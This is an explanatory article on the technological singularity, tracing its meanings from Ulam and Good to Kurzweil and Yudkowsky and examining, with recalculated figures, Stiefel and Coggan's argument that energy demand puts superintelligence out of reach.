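# The technological singularity and the argument that energy puts it out of reach

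## What does "technological singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point beyond which technical change is too fast or too strange for people to predict or control. In most versions, the cause is superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. In these versions, superintelligence usually follows artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. The idea dates from the 1950s and spread from mathematicians to science fiction writers and futurists, and later to economists and philosophers.

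One objection to the technological singularity is that it would take too much electricity. Computers need a great deal of power, while a human brain runs on very little. According to this argument, a superintelligence on anything like present hardware would therefore need more power than civilisation can supply, so a singularity cannot be near. Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan made the argument most fully in a 2023 perspective article. Judging it requires being clear about what "singularity" means, because writers have used the word for at least nine different things and only some of them need much energy.

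### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense comes from a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in his 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer. They had discussed the accelerating pace of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in any familiar form. Sandberg (2009) reprints the passage in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. It expresses the impression that change keeps speeding up and must lead somewhere, but it doesn't mention thinking machines or propose a mechanism.

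The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", better than any human at every intellectual task, and pointed out that designing machines is one such task. Such a machine would design better machines, which would design better ones still, at a rising rate. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, used the word "singularity" for the arrival of smarter-than-human minds, first in a 1983 magazine piece that compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. He developed the idea in a 1993 essay, excerpted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Vinge accepted Good's mechanism but focused on how it limits our ability to foresee the future. He described the singularity as the point at which "our old models must be discarded", because minds greater than ours will be shaping history.

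The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, describes the singularity as a period rather than a moment. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his definition, in which technology changes so fast during this period that it irreversibly transforms human life, from business to death. Kurzweil bases this on a general "law of accelerating returns", under which each generation of tools helps to build the next, and when one method, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limit, another takes over. He thought the resulting curves were smooth enough to use for forecasting.

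These accounts do not fit together well. Vinge held that nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, while Kurzweil drew graphs that run straight through it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sorted the confusion into three schools in a 2007 post for MIRI, with a modest and a strong claim for each:

- Accelerating change (Kurzweil). The modest claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past underestimates the near future. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, from which one can date new inventions with fair precision.
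- Event horizon (Vinge). The modest claim is that a world with smarter-than-human minds will differ in kind from ours. The strong claim is that it is absolutely unpredictable, since to know what such a mind would do you would have to be as smart as it is.
- Intelligence explosion (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). The modest claim is that smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits.

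Yudkowsky observed that the modest claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. Suppose someone predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law (the long-running tendency of chips to double in capacity every couple of years) past the arrival of superhuman AI. This forecast contradicts both other schools, because the strong event-horizon claim implies that such forecasts are impossible and the strong intelligence-explosion claim implies that progress would be much faster.

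The distinction also matters for the energy argument, because a slowdown in computer hardware would directly weaken Kurzweil's case but do less damage to Good's. Muehlhauser's (2012) defence of the intelligence explosion does not assume that Moore's law continues, that hardware sets the pace of software or that technological trends are exponential. Partly because people confuse these ideas, those who work on AI alignment (keeping AI systems to human intentions) no longer use the word "singularity" much, according to AISafety.info, an introductory site.

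### Good's argument, step by step

Good's reasoning takes up only a few sentences. Set out in order, it runs:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the process would leave human intelligence far behind.

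This is why Good said that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make. The second premise is hard to deny, and the third line follows from the first two. The fourth also requires that each generation's improvement does not shrink towards nothing, which people dispute heavily. Later writers have split the loop into parts. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates AI that improves software, AI that improves chip designs and AI that builds more chips.

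The energy argument disputes only premise 1, specifically the version that includes the word "soon." Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the year 2000. Stiefel and Coggan reply, in effect, that nobody could supply such a machine with enough energy to run.

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument more clearly in 2010. He wrote "AI" for human-level machine intelligence, "AI+" for intelligence beyond the human level and "AI++" for intelligence far beyond that. He argued that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something gets in the way. The step from AI to AI+ also requires that people make AI by an "extendible" method, one they can improve to get a better result. Ordinary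 human reproduction produces general intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't improve the process to produce greater intelligence.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, lists the defeaters that Chalmers considered. Some are structural: intelligence may have a ceiling, the process may fail to take off, returns may diminish, or improvement may get stuck at a local peak. Others are events, such as a disaster, a deliberate ban, or disinclination, which Chalmers and Hutter both thought the most likely. A third kind arises if the abilities that improve themselves do not improve the rest of intelligence. The list does not include a shortage of electricity separately. Such a shortage would prevent AI+, or even AI if a single human-level machine needed too much power. But Chalmers's "before long" allowed for centuries, so an obstacle that lasted thirty years would count against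 Kurzweil's timeline without refuting Chalmers's conclusion.

Hutter also distinguished between an "inward" explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer, and an "outward" explosion, in which more and more matter becomes computers of fixed efficiency. The distinction matters more for energy than he suggested, because power demand has to rise in an outward explosion but not in an inward one. He judged that present technology is doing both, since computers are getting faster and more numerous.

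### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a finite value. Whether a growing quantity reaches one depends on a single exponent.

Take some quantity x, which might be the stock of technical knowledge, and suppose that it grows in proportion to its own size:

dx/dt = kx

This is exponential growth, and its solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. The quantity keeps doubling every 0.693/k years. It becomes very large, but it is finite on any given date.

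Now suppose that a larger x also raises the percentage rate of growth. Add a positive number ε to the exponent:

dx/dt = kx^(1+ε)

This is hyperbolic growth. Dividing both sides by x^(1+ε) and integrating gives

x = x₀ / (1 − εk·x₀^ε·t)^(1/ε)

The bracket shrinks steadily as time passes, and at t = 1/(εk·x₀^ε) it reaches zero. At that date x is infinite.

If x starts at 1, k is 0.02 and ε is 1, growth begins at 2% a year in both cases. The hyperbolic solution is then 1/(1 − 0.02t), which becomes infinite in year 50.

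| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 45 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite |

For the first couple of decades, an observer with noisy data could hardly tell the two apart. The hyperbolic doublings take 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, for a total of 50 years. Yudkowsky made the same calculation for computers in 1996, in a passage that Hutter quotes. In his calculation, computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, the next doubling takes one year of calendar time, the one after that takes six months, and so on, for a total of four years including the first two.

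A smaller ε delays the singularity but does not prevent it. If ε is 0.1 and everything else stays the same, the model reaches infinity in year 500 instead of year 50. Sandberg considers the most solid result from this family of models to be that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth. This is true, but everything else is unlikely to stay the same for five hundred years.

Growth slightly faster than exponential can produce a middle case between the two curves, a "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but x stays finite at all times. Kurzweil settled on this case. In an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he doubted that anyone could justify an exponent above 1 for knowledge, and he thought infinite information unlikely. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, therefore does not believe in one in the mathematical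 sense. Sandberg complains that the word's mathematical meaning has led people to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical.

Some economists reject any growth model that contains an infinity. Sandberg thinks this is too strict, since a model can fit the present and near future well and still fail later. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and physicists read them as marking where the theory stops applying. On that reading, if a growth model reaches infinity at a certain date, something else must have taken over by then.

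A model's starting point can matter more than its exponent. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, modelled a community of computer scientists made up of people and machines, in which a larger community shortens the doubling time of computing power per dollar. In Sandberg's version of the calculation, the singularity arrives in under five years at one level of spending on AI, and in about 21 years at a hundredth of that spending. The amount spent hardly matters, but both periods start only once machines of near-human ability exist, so the model assumes what the energy argument denies.

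### The population that should have become infinite

There is one famous case of a hyperbola fitted to real data. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* with two colleagues. They took 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years and fitted a curve to them. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives the model in the form used above, with an ε of about 1. With the constants they found, the population in calendar year t is

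N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

At 2026.87, the bracket is zero and the predicted population is infinite. That decimal falls in mid-November, and von Foerster and his co-authors gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite.

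The reasoning behind the curve was serious, however. Fruit flies in a jar interfere with each other, so their numbers level off. But people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive, which makes growth speed up as numbers rise. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that world population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960 and that, to follow the curve, it would have had to double every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The formula gives about 96 billion people for the start of 2025, while the actual population is now about 8.3 billion.

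The curve fit past data well, and this was not luck. Yakovenko repeated the fit in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth was slow and exponential at first, then hyperbolic from around 1700, on a curve that would reach infinity in 2030.

Sandberg says the curve stopped fitting the data in about 1970, while a historian whom Gibbs interviewed says about 1993. Both are probably right about different measures. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, but the total had been slightly above the curve and took another generation to fall below it.

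The demographers in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) attribute much of the acceleration to falling death rates among children. Once nearly all children survive, there are few deaths left to prevent, and parents who expect their children to live tend to have fewer of them. The global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* reports the view of the economist Javier Birchenall, who finds nothing wrong with the mathematics but thinks von Foerster mistook a temporary phase of demography for a timeless law.

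Hyperbolic forecasts can be reasonable under some conditions, as the economist Michael Kremer's growth model, one of those that Sandberg reviews, suggests. In the model, more people have more ideas, better ideas feed more people, and the population grows hyperbolically as long as both links hold. The second link broke when richer societies stopped using their extra wealth to raise more children. An AI system that does skilled work might restore it, because a company can copy a program as fast as it can pay for machines to run it on. Sandberg finds that models with cheaply copyable minds generally produce extremely rapid growth until it is held back by the cost and supply of hardware, which needs electricity to run.

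### Joules, watts and FLOP/s

The joule is a unit of energy. Lifting a small apple one metre takes about one joule.

A watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. A 10-watt LED bulb uses ten joules each second it is on. Joules and watts are easy to mix up because electricity bills use a third unit, the kilowatt-hour, which is the energy used at a rate of a thousand watts for an hour, or 3.6 million joules. The output of power stations is measured in megawatts (millions of watts) and gigawatts (billions), and a large nuclear reactor delivers about one gigawatt.

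Computation has a similar pair of units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as multiplying 3.72 by 0.518, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done each second. A person who needs a hundred seconds to do that multiplication on paper works at 0.01 FLOP/s, while a modern games console runs at around ten trillion FLOP/s.

Efficiency is computing speed divided by power, measured in FLOP/s per watt, which is the same as FLOP per joule. In an undated blog post, *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Sandberg estimated that the world's general-purpose computers performed about a hundred billion billion (10²⁰) operations a second and used about one petawatt-hour (a trillion kilowatt-hours) of electricity a year, or an average of 114 gigawatts. Computers of the time therefore averaged a little under a billion operations per joule. The figures are old (the world then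 generated just over 22 petawatt-hours of electricity a year), but the whole energy argument rests on this kind of arithmetic.

### Nine meanings, and what each would cost in energy

Sandberg counted nine senses of "technological singularity" in the literature. The three largest groups are the ones Yudkowsky had already distinguished. After a lecture, someone asked Sandberg how much energy a singularity needs, and he considered that question for each sense in a blog post.

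| Meaning | Associated with | Energy demand |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change: exponential or faster growth of technology | Kurzweil, John Smart | Up or down, depending on whether efficiency outruns growth |
| B. Self-improving technology: better tools speed up the making of better tools | Gary Flake | Unclear |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Unclear |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute (now MIRI) | Unclear |
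| E. Prediction horizon: the future becomes impossible to foresee | Vinge | None implied |
| F. Phase transition: a shift to new forms of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen | Perhaps a large one-off amount, perhaps nothing in particular |
| G. Complexity disaster: growth drives a run of ever closer crises | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West | Rapidly rising |
| H. Inflexion point: progress is at its fastest and begins to slow | Theodore Modis | Nothing in particular |
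| I. Infinite progress in finite time | Hardly anyone | Ruled out by physics, in all normal circumstances |

Only the complexity disaster includes steeply rising energy demand in its definition, since resource shortages set off each crisis. Accelerating change may not raise demand much, because computing power had been growing at about the same pace as the efficiency of computers when Sandberg wrote, and the two trends roughly cancelled. Even an extremely intense singularity might use little power in total. Sandberg cites the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who measures complexity in watts per kilogram, and notes that a small, light system could score very high on that scale without using much power overall.

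By "singularity", most people now mean an intelligence explosion or superintelligence. Sandberg declined to estimate the energy these would require because nobody knew how complex the programs would have to be. The energy needs would be modest if superintelligence depends on smart insights, but could be very large if it takes a vast search through data. Stiefel and Coggan do give an estimate, starting from the human brain, the only working example of general intelligence.

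## How does the energy argument calculate that a superintelligence is out of reach?

The shortest version of the energy argument takes up a single paragraph. The physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, was answering a question about thinking machines that the website Edge had put to scientists. He looked forward to such machines but thought they were a long way off, for a reason he set out as a thought experiment:

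1. A computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). This is within a factor of two of all the power humanity uses.
2. A brain runs on about 10 watts, so the computer is worse by a factor of 10¹², or a million million.
3. The amount of arithmetic that computers do per watt had doubled about every three years over the previous decade.
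4. Forty doublings multiply efficiency by 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹². At three years each, they take 120 years.

He added that each doubling requires a fairly radical change in technology, and that forty doublings would almost certainly require changing the basic way computers compute. He could imagine no obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine apart from logistics.

The 120-year estimate depends heavily on the doubling time. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, preferred a figure from the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, who found that the energy needed for an operation halves every 1.57 years. At that rate, forty doublings take 63 years, which moves the date from 2135 to 2078.

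The wait depends even more on where the doublings can stop. Krauss calculated when a computer would match the brain's 10 watts, but people could run a mind-sized computer much earlier, as soon as they could supply its power. The table starts from his 10 terawatts and gives the wait for two easier targets, which he did not consider.

| Power the machine may draw | Comparable to | Doublings needed | Years at 3 per doubling | Years at 1.57 per doubling |
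|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 watts | a human brain | 40 | 120 | 63 |
| 20 megawatts | a leading supercomputer | 19 | 57 | 30 |
| 1 gigawatt | a large nuclear reactor | 13 | 40 | 21 |

At the faster rate, a single reactor could run the machine by about 2036, provided that efficiency keeps improving at that pace.

The 10-terawatt figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Krauss did not explain where it came from, and Sandberg could not tell which model of the brain it was based on. *Autonomous robots and the SP theory of intelligence* (2014) estimates that a conventional computer with the brain's abilities would need "gigawatts" of power and be the size of a football field. The two power estimates were made a year apart and differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

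### From ten million neurons to a human brain

Stiefel and Coggan published *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in October 2023 as a Perspective, a format for arguing a viewpoint rather than reporting new data. They derive their figure by comparing the power a computer needs to simulate brain tissue in detail with the power real brain tissue uses. They do not start from an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s because they suspect that the unit may not suit nervous systems at all.

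The simulation comes from the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, a Swiss university. According to its *FAQ*, the project aimed to reconstruct and simulate the brain digitally, starting with the mouse. A single cell contains over a trillion organic molecules, so nobody can map every detail of a brain by experiment, and the project built models to fill the gaps. Its simulations include circuits, individual cells and some of the molecules inside them.

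Stiefel and Coggan then scale up in five steps:

1. A simulated piece of mouse cortex (the brain's outer layer) with 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts. The computer took more than eight hours to produce one second of brain activity.
2. A whole mouse brain has about 100 million neurons, ten times as many, so simulating it would take 2.7 megawatts.
3. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, a thousand times as many again, so simulating it would take 2.7 gigawatts.
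4. A real human brain uses about 12 watts. They conclude that the brain is about 9 × 10⁸ times as efficient as the computer.
5. The simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than life, since eight hours is 28,800 seconds. They multiply by 3 × 10⁴ to correct for this and get a relative efficiency, f, of 2.7 × 10¹³.

The correction for slowness makes sense. A slow computer draws little power because it spreads the work over a long time, and to keep up with a living brain it would need about 30,000 times the hardware running side by side. (This assumes that the work divides neatly between machines, which is generous to the computer.)

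The same figures give the energy used per neuron. Running at 270 kilowatts for eight hours uses 7.8 billion joules, or about 778 joules per simulated second for each of the 10 million neurons. To run in real time, one simulated neuron would draw about 778 watts, roughly as much as a small microwave oven. A real neuron uses about a tenth of a billionth of a watt, based on its share of the brain's 12 watts.

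Scaling up by the number of neurons is rough, because the simulated tissue was cortex and most human neurons are elsewhere. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a human brain simulation based on brain scans, put only about 16 billion of its 86 billion neurons in the cortex. Most of the others are small cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and should take less computation to simulate. Human cortical neurons, however, are larger than those of mice and should take more. The first error makes the estimate too high and the second makes it too low, but neither seems large enough to matter much when the result is hundreds of times the American electricity supply.

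### The Erasi equation

A machine equal to one brain would not yet be a superintelligence, so Stiefel and Coggan add two more multipliers. They call the result the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

Here E_ASI is the power the superintelligence needs, E_brain is the power one brain uses (12 watts), and f is the relative efficiency. G is the number of brains the machine must match, and s is the margin by which it must beat them.

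They set G at 8 billion, the whole human population. They reason that humans achieve far more together than alone, so a superintelligence would have to outdo the species rather than one person. The head count is a rough approximation, since they accept that ten people working together do not produce exactly ten times the output of one. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and people often say that a superintelligence would be to humans as humans are to apes.

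Their best guess is then

12 W × (2.7 × 10¹³) × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 = 7.78 × 10²⁴ W

They also give a "much more optimistic" version, in which the machine has to beat only one human brain:

12 W × (2.7 × 10¹³) × 1 × 3 = 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W

The United States had a generating capacity of 1.2 × 10¹² watts in February 2022. This is what its power stations could produce if they all ran at full output, so actual generation is lower. By the argument's estimates, the one-brain machine would need about 800 times that capacity. The machine that beats all humanity would need 6.5 trillion times that capacity, or about 2% of the Sun's total output.

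Stiefel and Coggan liken their formula to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several uncertain quantities. They invite readers to try other values, but expect any reasonable set to give an energy demand orders of magnitude above the energy use of a large industrial country.

### An error of a factor of four

The printed ratio of 9 × 10⁸ does not follow from the other figures. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸, a quarter of the printed ratio, which would be right only for a brain that ran on 3 watts. The paper says that some of the brain's 12 watts goes to building and maintaining cells rather than computing, but it gives this as a reason why 9 × 10⁸ is too low, not as part of the calculation.

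Correcting the division lowers f from 2.7 × 10¹³ to about 6.75 × 10¹². The power needed to beat all humanity becomes 1.9 × 10²⁴ watts, and the power needed to beat one brain becomes 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts. These corrected figures are not in the article. Even the smaller one is about 200 times American generating capacity, so correcting the error does not bring a superintelligence within reach.

The correction does reveal something odd about the equation. To get f, one divides the power of the simulation by the power of a brain. The equation then multiplies f by the power of a brain, and the two cancel. What remains is

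E_ASI = (power needed to simulate one brain in real time) × G × s

The brain's low energy use therefore has no effect on the predicted demand of a superintelligence. If human brains used a thousand watts each, f would be much smaller but the predicted demand would be the same. It depends entirely on the energy use of the Blue Brain simulation, multiplied by the number of brains to beat and the margin.

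Brain simulations have already become faster. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, researchers from the institute in Seattle and several Japanese organisations simulated an entire mouse cortex in 2025 on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation had nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses (the connections between neurons). Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that each neuron consisted of hundreds of interacting compartments and that a second of activity took at most 32 seconds to simulate. Blue Brain's simulation of about the same number of neurons had taken over eight hours.

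Much of the speed came from a bigger machine. Fugaku draws 18 megawatts on average and 30 megawatts at peak, according to RIKEN (2025), the research institute that runs it. This is around a hundred times what the Blue Brain simulation drew. For the 9 million neurons given in the paper's title, Fugaku's power works out at between 64 and 107 joules per neuron per simulated second, compared with 778 for Blue Brain. The same steps as before then give 19 to 32 terawatts for a machine three times as capable as one human brain.

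That is roughly an eighth to a thirteenth of the corrected figure, but still at least 16 times American capacity. The comparison is loose because the two simulations differ in biological detail. The Fugaku model leaves out plasticity (the brain's ability to change its own connections) and the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. Arkhipov warned that being able to run such a model does not make it complete or accurate.

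### What the result depends on

The arithmetic leads to the conclusion only if four further claims are true:

1. A machine can match human intelligence only by doing as much computation as a human brain, in the same time.
2. The cost of a detailed simulation is a fair measure of how much computation a brain does.
3. A superintelligence has to outperform the combined brains of humanity or, in the optimistic version, three human brains.
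4. Computers will remain about as efficient as the one that ran the simulation.

Stiefel and Coggan support the claim about equal computation with an analogy. A car is very different from an ox, but both do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. They argue that the designers of a superintelligence likewise cannot avoid the computation, whatever design they choose.

The analogy is weaker than it looks. Physics fixes the work needed to move the cart, but not how much fuel the car burns or how much grass the ox eats. More importantly, no similar law fixes the number of steps in a calculation. One can add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 with 999 additions, or multiply 1,000 by 1,001 and halve the result. There may be no such shortcut for thinking, but that has to be shown.

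The claim about simulation can be false even if the first claim is true. A simulation has to calculate everything its builders include, whether or not it contributes to thought. Modelling a weather system in detail may take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean the weather itself involves that many calculations. Blue Brain's researchers wanted a tool for neuroscience, so they had good reason to include biology that an engineer might leave out.

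The computing power needed to simulate a brain varies enormously with how much detail the simulation includes. By the article's figures, simulating a human brain in real time would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, about 400,000 times the median of the published estimates that Sandberg cites. A simpler simulation by Feng and colleagues covers 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and it ran on one existing machine at a supercomputing centre in Shenzhen. Its neurons just add up incoming signals, leak some of the total away and fire at a threshold. Its synapses never change, because the team found the biological evidence too thin to model learning across a whole brain.

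Stiefel and Coggan would not accept such a model as equivalent to a brain. They write that highly simplified "point neurons", which treat a whole cell as a single point, will "certainly not suffice". They may be right, but no simulation, simple or detailed, has produced anything like human thought, so existing simulations don't show how much detail intelligence needs.

More efficient computers than the one behind the estimate were available in 2023. *Blue Brain Project Installs HPE Supercomputer* (Feldman, 2018) describes the project's fifth-generation machine as not particularly large even when it was new, with a peak speed of just over a quadrillion FLOP/s. The simulation in the article ran at about 5.4 billion FLOP/s per watt. The article names Frontier as the fastest supercomputer of the day, and its speed and power figures for Frontier work out to about 80 billion FLOP/s per watt. If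 the simulation could use Frontier's full speed, it would need about one-fifteenth of the power. It probably could not, because brain simulations spend much of their time fetching data from memory, but the article does not discuss the difference in efficiency.

### How the authors defend their premises

Stiefel and Coggan defend their argument mainly by saying that there are no shortcuts. They do not count, for example, 20,000 lines of very clever code as a solution, because they say clever algorithms are not robust, flexible or adaptable and so are not truly intelligent. For the same reason, they do not count success in limited areas, such as finding a way through a maze or writing text, as evidence of intelligence equal to ours.

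The claim that equal intelligence takes equal computation risks being true by definition. If a program did some intellectual task with less computation than a brain, a defender of the claim could always say that the program had taken a shortcut and was therefore not intelligent. But the argument also includes a test that could count against the claim. Under this test, a machine equals human intelligence only when it has the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. A machine that passed on a few megawatts would refute the claim.

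They also answer the objection that a machine could copy what neurons do without copying the biology. They call this "emulation", although other writers often use that word for an especially faithful copy of a brain. They agree that emulation is possible and accept an estimate that it would be a thousand times more efficient than simulation, but they don't explain how that figure was calculated. They think this would "only reduce, but not solve" the problem.

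The paper's conclusion is that, under any reasonable set of assumptions, a superintelligence would need orders of magnitude more power than a large country. That holds for a machine that has to beat all humanity, but not for the paper's optimistic case. That case needs a thousandth of 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, which is 9.7 × 10¹¹ watts, or about 80% of American generating capacity. With the division corrected, it needs 2.4 × 10¹¹ watts, or about 20%, though a single machine that used a fifth of the country's capacity would still be absurdly expensive.

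An earlier version of the article may explain why Stiefel and Coggan missed this. Their 2023 preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, included the thousandfold saving in the optimistic case. But it gave the slowdown as 3 × 10⁵, although eight hours for one second is only about 3 × 10⁴. This made the result ten times too high, at about 10¹³ watts, which is well above American capacity. In the published version, they corrected the slowdown but left out the saving.

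| | Preprint | Published article | Article with the division corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁴ |
| Relative efficiency, f | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 6.75 × 10¹² |
| Brains to match, G | 8 million | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Power to beat the group | 7.78 × 10²² W | 7.78 × 10²⁴ W | 1.9 × 10²⁴ W |
| Power to beat one brain | 10¹³ W (with emulation) | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ W |
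| Same, relative to US capacity | 8 times | 800 times | 200 times |

The benchmark for humanity also changed. In the preprint, Stiefel and Coggan supposed that about 1% of people plan and coordinate for the rest, and that they spend a tenth of their lives doing it, which gave 8 million brains. In the article they counted everyone, and this change alone raised the requirement a thousandfold. Neither number comes from a measurement of how much thinking a society does, so the group result is best read as an illustration of how large the answer can get.

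The authors also argue that their estimate is a lower bound, because even the Blue Brain simulation did not yet include many of the processes by which brain cells may handle information, such as changes in the strength of synapses, proteins that switch between shapes, and direct electrical contacts between neurons. Adding these processes would certainly increase the energy the simulation needs, but it would increase the energy a superintelligence needs only if intelligence depends on reproducing them.

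They consider new kinds of hardware too, and find none that would help soon:

- Reversible computing, which can in principle avoid losing energy as heat, would probably be too slow.
- Quantum computing was too limited. Their example is a machine from 2017 with 2,000 quantum bits, which was about 3,600 times faster than existing supercomputers but took up a space of three metres by two by three.
- Optical computing would greatly improve the movement of data between parts of a computer, but not the computation itself.

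These answers are reasonable, but they concern replacements for ordinary chips. The article doesn't estimate how much more efficient ordinary chips might become, and Krauss based his whole timeline on such an estimate.

### What they do not claim

Stiefel and Coggan think superintelligence is possible in principle, and they reject other researchers' view that only living organisms can have agency. But they conclude that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future on present computer designs. They suggest that people might achieve it by imitating biology much more closely, perhaps with large organic molecules that compute at several scales at once, or with cultured brain tissue.

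The preprint made the claim more strongly. Its title calls the limit "hard", and its abstract says that the energy use of present computers "will prevent" a superintelligence. In the published abstract, the same technology poses "a significant if not insurmountable barrier". The description of the microchip approach changed from "doomed to fail" to "likely doomed to fail in this task". Both estimates of the power required rose a hundredfold from the preprint to the published version.

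The article also makes a second, weaker argument that does not involve physics. Stiefel and Coggan describe AGI as a niche within AI research. They say that most of the field works on classification and navigation, and that a superintelligence will not appear by accident any more than nuclear weapons did. They concede that this does not rule out a superintelligence. Describing AGI as a niche was already doubtful in 2023, when OpenAI, whose chatbot they discuss, had AGI as its stated mission.

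In their only mention of the singularity, they credit the word to von Neumann and say it means a time when people could upload their "virtual brains" into a computer world and become immortal. This is puzzling, because the conversation with von Neumann that Ulam recalled had nothing to do with uploading, and Good and Vinge didn't mean uploading either.

However, the calculation fits uploading better than superintelligence. Someone who wants to preserve a particular person in a computer has a reason to copy that person's brain in fine detail, since it is hard to know which details make them who they are. The energy needed for a detailed simulation is therefore a sensible place to start for uploading, but less so for Good's ultraintelligent machine, which does not have to resemble anyone's brain.

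## Does a machine need as much computation as a brain, or as all brains?

The energy needed to simulate a brain in detail matters for a superintelligence only if thinking itself takes that much energy. Stiefel and Coggan think it does, because they hold that equal intelligence takes equal computation. Checking this requires an estimate of how much computation a brain does, and published estimates run from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations a second.

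That spread arises mainly because researchers disagree about which processes inside a neuron count as computation. Uncertainty about basic anatomy explains very little of it, because they agree that a human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, and most of their synapse counts fall within a factor of ten.

### What to count

A neuron collects signals through its dendrites, which are branching fibres covered in synapses. If enough charge builds up, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to the synapses of other neurons. The simplest way to estimate the brain's computation is to count how often a spike reaches a synapse.

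In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated the brain's computation by counting the spikes its synapses receive. The report was for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when AI might match people. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith estimated that each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events a second. In the simplest model, each spike adds a number to the receiving neuron's running total, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith also allowed up to 100 FLOPs per event, in case synapses do more complex processing, which raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

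Another approach is to model the machinery that makes a neuron fire. Spikes happen because channels in the cell's membrane open and let charged atoms (ions) through, and a classic set of equations, the Hodgkin-Huxley model, tracks these currents. Sandberg puts its cost at about 1,200 FLOPs for each millisecond simulated. The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich devised a model that leaves out the ion currents and still behaves much like a real neuron, and it needs 13. Multiplying each figure up to a whole brain gives very different totals:

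| Model | FLOPs per millisecond | Applied to | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich | 13 | each of 100 billion neurons | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | each of 100 billion neurons | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
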